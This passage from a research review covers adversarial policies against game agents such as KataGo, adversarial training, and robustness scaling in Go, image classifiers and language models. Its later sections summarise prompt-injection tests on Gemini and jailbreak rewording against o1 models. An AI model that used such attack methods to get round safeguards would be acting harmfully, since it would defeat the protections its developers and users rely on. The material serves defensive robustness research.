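2. Keep the new position only if KataGo's strongest network, examining 800 positions, finds that each stone is worth about as much as a pass and that the winning chances have changed by no more than 10 percentage points.
3. Count a success if the program under attack chose a good move before the change but now chooses one that costs it at least 50 points of winning chance, although the earlier move is still good.

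They also ran a version that tries to make the program misjudge its winning chances by at least 50 points. The table gives the share of games in which each version succeeded against KataGo.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Wrong estimate | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages come from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so 58% means 11 games. A game counts as a success if the method finds a single failure in it, and a typical game had about 600,000 possible altered positions. If KataGo misjudged only one altered position in 100,000, a typical game would still contain about six failures. The result therefore resembles the geometric account of image classifiers, in which errors are very rare but lie close to almost every ordinary input.

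Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 failures. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They could confirm every wrong move the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because search removes the most obvious mistakes first.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history is unrealistic. They also point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could simply make it resign.

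The move history is also part of what misleads the network. Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied too heavily on the latest move. In one example, the network found the right reply once it also received White's last real move. Averaging the network's answers over two orderings of the recent moves lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Some of the failures therefore depend on a history that normal play wouldn't produce, but most remained after the averaging.

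Without search, KataGo and three other programs (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Taiwanese program CGI) could be led by two added stones to a move that lowered their chance of winning by at least 70 percentage points in 82% to 93% of games. KataGo, by far the strongest, was the hardest to push into a wrong move. But its value estimate was easier to mislead than that of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so its playing strength protected only its choice of moves.

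Lan and colleagues also tested a network trained by AlphaZero's method to play NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. To check the network's moves, they used a conventional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against it. In 10 of 20 games, they found a position where the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could detect. This is evidence that the weakness isn't confined to Go, but it doesn't show whether other ways of training produce it, since this network had also learned through self-play.

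Lan and colleagues' method couldn't steer a program into such a position through ordinary moves. They called this an open problem and didn't think the pass attack had solved it, because KataGo wins those games once the players remove the dead stones. The cyclic attack has since solved it for a different family of positions.

### Football, traffic and missing moves

More recent studies cover a wider range of tasks, but they often give the attacker a different kind of power. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched automatically for failures of TiZero, an agent that controls a team in a football video game. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location and stores, for each cell, the starting position it has found from which TiZero falls furthest behind a reference policy. It repeatedly alters a stored position and keeps the new one if TiZero does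 worse by the same measure.

One kind of failure the search found involves the offside rule. The comparison with a reference policy is useful because it separates mistakes from positions in which any team would struggle. But the search can place the players anywhere, so a real opponent might never be able to create these positions. This makes the result closer to Lan and colleagues' altered boards than to the cyclic attack.

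Peng and colleagues studied "neutral" attackers, which share a battlefield or a road with the victims but neither compete with them nor help them. The attacker can't see the victim's reward, so it is rewarded instead for damaging the victim or delaying its task. A separate network estimates this reward from the attacker's limited observations. The attack cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. In two driving simulations, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection.

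These are large effects from attackers with limited access, but they don't establish that the victims made avoidable mistakes. A car that brakes or blocks a lane at the wrong moment can delay a competent driver. Peng and colleagues found that the attack worked better with more attackers and on harder tasks, which we would also expect if the attackers were just making the task harder. A test like the one with the blinded runner would help distinguish the two explanations.

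In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to change the rules of poker by learning which legal options to take away from an agent and in which situations. In a 40-card version of Leduc poker, a DQN agent lost 0.09 a hand under normal rules, 0.63 when options were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose them. The loss to the attacker was 4.8 times the loss with random removal. In the standard six-card game, where Kujur made both kinds of removal affect the same number of situations, the ratio was about 2.2.

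Agents that used a lookup table instead of a neural network did just as badly. One such agent, trained with Q-learning, went from winning 0.05 a hand in the standard game to losing 3.50. That rules out deep networks as the cause, but the agents may not have been making mistakes. A perfect poker player who can't fold bad hands or raise with good ones will also lose money. The experiment measures how much an agent depends on particular options, and it falls outside the definition of an adversarial policy, which may use only moves the rules allow.

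### Partners that refuse to cooperate

All the clearest attacks come from contests, where the attacker's gain is the victim's loss. In a cooperative game, the obvious way to lower a partner's score is to stop cooperating, which reveals nothing about the partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. The victim can play A or B, and its partner should choose the action that goes with it. The partner can also play E, which loses both of them a point whatever the victim does.

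An attacker that tries to minimise the victim's score always plays E. The victim's two actions score the same against E, so the attack doesn't expose a mistake, and the victim learns nothing from training against it.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to some policy its partner could have. This rules out E, which is never a best reply. If the victim always plays A, a rational attacker chooses the action that goes with B. The victim still scores badly, but it can learn to do better, because playing A and B half the time each guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. To enforce rationality in practice, they train the attacker only to score well alongside a second agent, which steers the attacker's learning towards policies that expose the victim's flaws. They report that this uncovers real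 flaws in agents already trained to cooperate.

Requiring the attacker to be rational changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because the best reply to the victim is rational by definition. The attackers in Go therefore meet the requirement automatically. Cooperative agents may well have more weaknesses for an attacker to find, because their partners in self-play share the reward and so gain by avoiding a weakness, whereas an opponent would gain by exposing it. The weakness therefore never comes up in training.

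### Agents that trained differently

If the self-play view is right, agents trained against varied opponents, or with equilibrium methods, should be harder to exploit. Exploitability can be measured exactly only in small games. *Student of Games* (2021) reports it for three standard learning methods in Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The figures are in big blinds per hand, and a perfect player would score zero.

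| Method | Uses a neural network | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (best agent) | yes | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| DQN | yes | about 0.25 | about 0.9 |
| Q-learning with a table | no | about 0.25 | about 1.3 |

Q-learning, which used no network, was the most exploitable agent in Leduc and no better than DQN in Kuhn. A good poker player has to vary their play, but DQN and Q-learning both look for the single best action in each situation. In these games, the learning method explains much more of the exploitability than the network does. The A2C figures are for the best agent the researchers trained, so other A2C agents may be much more exploitable.

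*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a larger comparison with similar results, in which Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability on standard games with hidden information. After the researchers tuned ordinary policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C, and added a simple penalty that stabilises learning, these methods matched or beat the specialised equilibrium methods. So low exploitability in small games doesn't seem to require a population of opponents or an explicit average of past strategies.

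There is much less evidence for large games. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with populations may produce more robust agents than self-play does, though it requires more computation. They mention work by Czempin and Gleave from 2022 and the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Besides its main agents, the league contained "exploiters" that were trained to find weaknesses in the other agents. Gleave and colleagues' attackers did much the same, but the league's main agents kept learning from their defeats. That ought to fix weaknesses that ordinary self-play leaves, but we can't tell from strong results on the StarCraft ladder whether it did.

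Training against a pool of past opponents is not enough by itself to make an agent robust. The humanoid robots had trained against random older versions of their opponents and still fell over in front of a robot lying on the ground. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program in which human players found exploits, also trained partly against its own past versions. Old copies of an agent probably share most of its weaknesses, so they add less variety than you would expect from their number.

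Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, is the largest test of equilibrium methods. Wang and colleagues put its game tree at 10^175 times the size of Go's. In 2022, Perolat and colleagues presented DeepNash, which reached the top level of play with a method designed to converge on an equilibrium. Ataraxos, a later program by Sokota and colleagues, was superhuman. According to Straka and colleagues, Ataraxos used a single policy-gradient learner with a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. These results show that equilibrium methods work at a scale where nobody can calculate exploitability. However, they are wins against people, and KataGo also beat many people but still lost to opponents trained against it.

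An agent can beat the strongest human players without special protection against exploitation, as Straka and colleagues' agent did in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each side sees only the area around its own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, only against its current self, with no league or past opponents. It then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games during two months on the public ladder.

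Two months of public play is a real test, since anyone who found a reliable trick could have used it repeatedly, but it can still miss a weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before a trained attacker exposed its trouble with rings of stones, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it earlier. People mostly look for good moves, so they were less likely to find the cyclic attack, which consists largely of bad ones.

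Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they call for researchers to try the same attack on strong agents in other games. None of the experiments described here does this. The robot tasks and the small poker games are too easy, and TiZero's failures began from positions that the search had set up. Chess would be informative because AlphaZero learned it by the same method as Go, so a difference in vulnerability would have to come from the game. Generals.io would be easy to test because Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one GPU. Other researchers could use these to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the agent.

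## Whether the same defences work and fail in every domain

If Go programs, image classifiers and language models fail for the same reason, a defence that works for one should help the others. Researchers have widely tried three defences: training a model on attacks, making it larger, and giving it more computing time for each answer.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

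minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of max over d in S of L(f_w(x + d), y)

Here w stands for the weights, x is an image with the correct label y, and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

Suppose one set of weights gives an image a loss of 0.1, which an attacker can raise to 5. Another set gives it a loss of 0.4, which an attacker can raise only to 0.9. Ordinary training would pick the first set, and adversarial training would pick the second.

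Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it. For images, the usual method takes ten small steps in directions that raise the loss, which makes training take about nine times as much computation. In Go, S contains every legal way of playing against the program, and finding a harmful one means training a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues used between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days to train each attacker in their largest defence experiment, and their final network had trained against nine attackers. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best image network on 300 million different images, calculating a new attack for each one. A Go program therefore gets much less varied training, whatever the cause of its weakness.

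Adversarial training also requires the developer to choose S, the set of attacks to train against, in advance. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a more basic problem than the compute it requires. Image researchers can define S with a single number because they set the limit on the attacker's changes themselves. Developers of language models can't list every harmful way of wording a request, so they train against known attacks, and others may be found later.

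### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A defence can pass a test only because the attack used is unsuited to it. Many attacks on image networks find adversarial examples by following the gradient of the error. If a defence adds a step that makes the gradient useless, those attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that adaptive attacks evaded all ten methods tested for detecting altered images. Seven of nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on obscuring the gradient, and attackers got around all seven. In a later review, researchers broke thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. Adversarial training has held up much better.

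Some other defences have also withstood attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences for systems that locate objects in pictures. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but not another, PAD. According to the paper, this is partly because PAD contains a complex model that makes gradients hard to use. That is a reason for caution, since unusable gradients made the 2018 defences look better than they were.

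An attack needs to be retuned for each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 versions of one learned observation attack, each trained with different settings. Most of the versions in the strongest 5% against one defence were not in the strongest 5% against another. A researcher who tunes the attack on one agent and reuses those settings on the rest will therefore overestimate how robust some of them are.

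Adaptive attacks can also do worse than older ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests in which attackers planted instructions in material that Google's Gemini 2.0 language model would read. Across eight defences and three kinds of attack, the adaptive version did at least as well as the older one in 16 of 24 cases. The older attack did better in the other eight, presumably because the search for a new one went badly. A sound test therefore includes the older attacks too, and rates each defence by its result against the most damaging attack.

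### KataGo's practice on ring positions

KataGo's training had included ring positions since December 2022, and by May 2023 it won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original cyclic attacker without using search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the Go researchers' website. The older network had lost every game under the same conditions.

The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new network. It still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. They did the same with later networks:

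- The May 2023 network lost 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000. Training the attacker took 13% as much compute as training the network.
- The December 2023 network lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its attacker also took 13% as much compute.
- The May 2024 network lost 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its attacker took 9% as much compute.

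These compute figures include training the earlier attackers that each new one started from. Adapting an existing attacker to the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimate it took to train the network.

Each KataGo network faced a different attacker, so the rising losses don't show that KataGo was getting worse. The last attacker won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the attacker trained for that network. The network was therefore more vulnerable than the 27% win rate indicated.

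KataGo's training worked against the attacks it covered. The attacker that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games won only 3% against the May 2024 network at the same 4,096 visits. Between the two versions, KataGo's developers had added positions from that attacker's games to its training data.

The effect on human attackers was uneven. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, failed more than 20 times before copying the first of these two attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He copied the second, which uses bigger rings, on his third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits.

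KataGo's developers have since released larger networks and, in 2026, transformer networks, so these win rates may not hold for current versions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used ring positions in well under 1% of training games. Tseng and colleagues instead took the 2022 KataGo network that had lost to the original attacker and had it play 18% of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Once it had learned to win, they trained the attacker against the improved network. They completed nine rounds of this cycle.

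In each round, the network soon beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the attackers used a crude strategy that a person could easily stop.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the final network. They started it from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet specialised in rings, and gave it no access to the networks from the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network.

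This attacker rediscovered rings by itself. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatened to cut the network's ring in two. The network could have saved the ring by capturing some of those stones, but it connected the two parts instead, which used up the ring's last liberty.

The network was still unsafe at 4,096 visits. The attacker from the ninth round, which had used 26% as much compute as the network, won 59% of games with that much search and 42% at 65,536 visits. The new attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and a second new attacker, which passed on its first few turns, won 5%, down from 91% at 512 visits. These low rates therefore reflect the limits of those two attackers.

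The compute percentages make the attack look less compute-intensive than it was, because most of the network's total is the 21,681 GPU-days of KataGo's original training. The network's extra training over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, while the attacker that won 81% of its games took 1,401, about five times as many.

Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore want faster ways to produce varied attacks, or training methods that teach a network more from each one. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker has no fixed target, and training with a population of opponents or towards an equilibrium.

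### How far image classifiers have come

Most researchers compare image defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network against the same combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 75.28% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best result is 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the limit is 4/255.

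The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and the leaderboard doesn't include every network. Zaremba and colleagues cite one from that year that reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under attack. Ordinary networks get almost every image wrong under attacks like these, so adversarial training has achieved a lot, even against attackers who can use the network's weights.

This protection covers only the changes in S. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* states that adversarial training does not transfer between threat models, the sets of actions an attacker may take. The paper gives no figures, but the claim fits Korkmaz's result for the resistant Pong agent, which failed when the attacker worked under a different kind of limit.

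There is a close parallel in Go, where a network trained to defend against rings lost to the gift attack. The Go result is worse in one way, because the defended networks also lost to new kinds of ring, which a person would consider the same threat.

### The price of robustness

Adversarial training also makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. The top adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. In Bunzel's comparisons of networks with the same design, the adversarially trained ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

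The theory of Ilyas and colleagues explains why making a classifier robust could reduce its normal accuracy. Suppose one pattern in an image predicts the label 95% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it. A second pattern predicts the label 90% of the time, and an attacker can't affect it. A classifier that relies on the first pattern is right 95% of the time normally and 5% of the time under attack. One that relies on the second is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, so its normal accuracy is five percentage points lower.

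Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for real images. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who concluded from a theoretical analysis that the trade-off is inherent, and other researchers who argue that better definitions or training can remove it.

Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well against ordinary opponents and resisting attackers. The rules determine the best result from every position, so a perfect player would make no mistakes against either. Any trade-off would have to come from the limits of a particular network or its training.

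Their own network did become weaker at normal play. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo network it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits. Playing 18% of its training games against a bad opponent may have contributed to this. The researchers had also simplified KataGo's training, for example by using only one set of scoring rules, which may account for some of the decline. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while they practised on rings, though they used far fewer games for this.

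### Larger models and more training data

Bartoldson and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on attacks and fitted a formula to the results. With training images of perfect quality, it reduces to:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

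The formula predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. People did about as well in a small test on images that had fooled the researchers' best network. They made mistakes because some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, but there is still room to improve from 75% to 90%.

Closing that gap through scale alone would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so it could easily be wrong, and better training methods could change it. Scale does help, though slowly. On ImageNet, greatly enlarging both the model and its adversarial training produced the network with 71% accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by more than ten points over earlier work.

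For language models, size alone is an unreliable defence. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of models, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, mostly on tasks with a definite right answer. In one family, when models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was to recognise spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

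*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack. It compared only models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so today's largest models may behave differently.

Model size helped more when combined with adversarial training. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. When the researchers slightly changed the position of the attacker's text in the prompt, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less, but no model was reliably protected after a bigger change.

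This looks much like KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring. It also raises the possibility that a larger Go network would learn more from each attack. The Go experiments can't test this because none of them varied network size alone.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own compute. But larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence. If that trend continues, defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

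### More time to think

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning protects two 2024 OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks without training them on those attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, attacks often stopped working almost entirely once the models reasoned for long enough.

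Longer reasoning helped less when the rules were vague. It did not lower attackers' success rate when they reworded a harmful request until it was no longer clear that answering would break the developer's policy. However, people trying to get o1-preview to break its rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning protected smaller, openly available models as well, but made them less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps.

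Reasoning was much less effective against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that the longest reasoning in OpenAI's tests only reduced the success rate of attacks using one set of images from 46% to 39%. They suggest that reasoning helps only if a model already partly understands the altered input.

Researchers tested three versions of a model that reads both images and text: one with little or no adversarial training, one with some, and one with a lot. They told each version to ignore text planted in an image, then measured how hard it was for an attacker to force a chosen reply. The instruction clearly protected the version with the most adversarial training, but it made no real difference to the middle version and made the least trained one slightly easier to attack. Longer reasoning also did little to protect a larger reasoning model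 until the researchers hardened the part that processes images.

A Go program's counterpart to reasoning is search. If the same principle held in Go, extra search should help a network more after adversarial training. The published win rates allow a rough check, using the attacker's odds, which are its wins divided by its losses. The list shows how much each doubling of search cut those odds on average:

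- original KataGo network against the original attacker: 21%
- December 2023 network against its attacker: 33%
- May 2024 network against its attacker: 19%
- final network of the nine rounds against the ninth-round attacker: 16%
- the same network against the new attacker that won 81% at 512 visits: 79%

The figures cover different ranges of search, and the first is based on only 50 games. Even so, they show no consistent gain from adversarial training. The last two come from the same network, so the value of extra search depends heavily on the attack.

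Tseng and colleagues found that their defended programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves that stayed at 512 visits. Extra search therefore helped less against these otherwise weak attackers than against a superhuman opponent.

Search has an advantage over reasoning about an image. A Go program has the exact rules of the game, so a deep enough search will correct a wrong first estimate. A model that reasons about an altered photograph still depends on the output of its image-processing network, and further reasoning doesn't give it an independent reading of the photograph.

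### A common cause or a common difficulty?

The table sets out what each remedy achieves and what it leaves unsolved.

| Domain | Training on attacks | Larger models | More search or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Stops known attackers, but new ring attacks still win | Stronger networks still lose; effect of size alone unknown | Stops some attackers, but others win 42% to 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
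| Image classifiers | 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within the pixel budget, but no reliable protection outside it and lower ordinary accuracy | Slow gains when combined with training on attacks, with a predicted ceiling near 90% | Little gain unless the model already has some resistance |
| Language models | Large gains against familiar attacks, but unfamiliar ones can get through | Unreliable alone, but makes training on attacks carry over better | Large gains on clear-cut tasks, but little on vague ones and a loss if the attacker can read the reasoning |

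Training on attacks follows a similar pattern in all three domains, but that is weak evidence of a common cause. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can choose it after seeing the defence, so we would expect a long record of broken defences even if each system had failed for its own reasons. For example, the patch against the pass attack was a handwritten rule, not a learned one, and an attacker still found a way to exploit it.

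Networks learn narrowly from the attacks they are trained on. KataGo's networks learned to handle some ring attacks but not others, and language models lost protection when the attacker's text appeared in a different position. A person who understands one ring attack can stop nearly all of them. The systems seem to share this weakness, which makes all of them hard to repair. But the weakness concerns how networks respond to training on attacks, and they could have become vulnerable in the first place for different reasons.

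The clearest difference seems to be that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks much better on images than in Go. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies three-quarters of images correctly under attack, and Zhang and colleagues proved that small changes to the input would not alter their Pong agent's actions in the test games. The defended Go programs lost most of their games to new attackers at moderate amounts of search.

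But the tests aren't equally hard. The image attacker must stay within the set of changes that the network trained on, while the Go attacker may make any legal move. The defended Go programs nearly always win when attackers repeat strategies from the training games, and image defences also often fail against changes outside the set used in training. Most of the difference could therefore come from how much freedom the attacker has.

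The domains differ a little more clearly in whether defences reduce ordinary performance. Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts that an image classifier must give up some useful patterns to become robust, and classifiers trained to resist attacks are indeed less accurate. There is no such reason to expect a Go program to play worse after it learns about rings of stones.

A fairer comparison would limit attacks in Go, as the pixel budget limits attacks on images, perhaps to a broad, fixed family of ring positions. Researchers could train a network on a large and varied sample of that family, then let attackers search the rest. If the network became robust without playing worse, while image classifiers kept losing accuracy however much data they had, the two weaknesses would probably have different causes.
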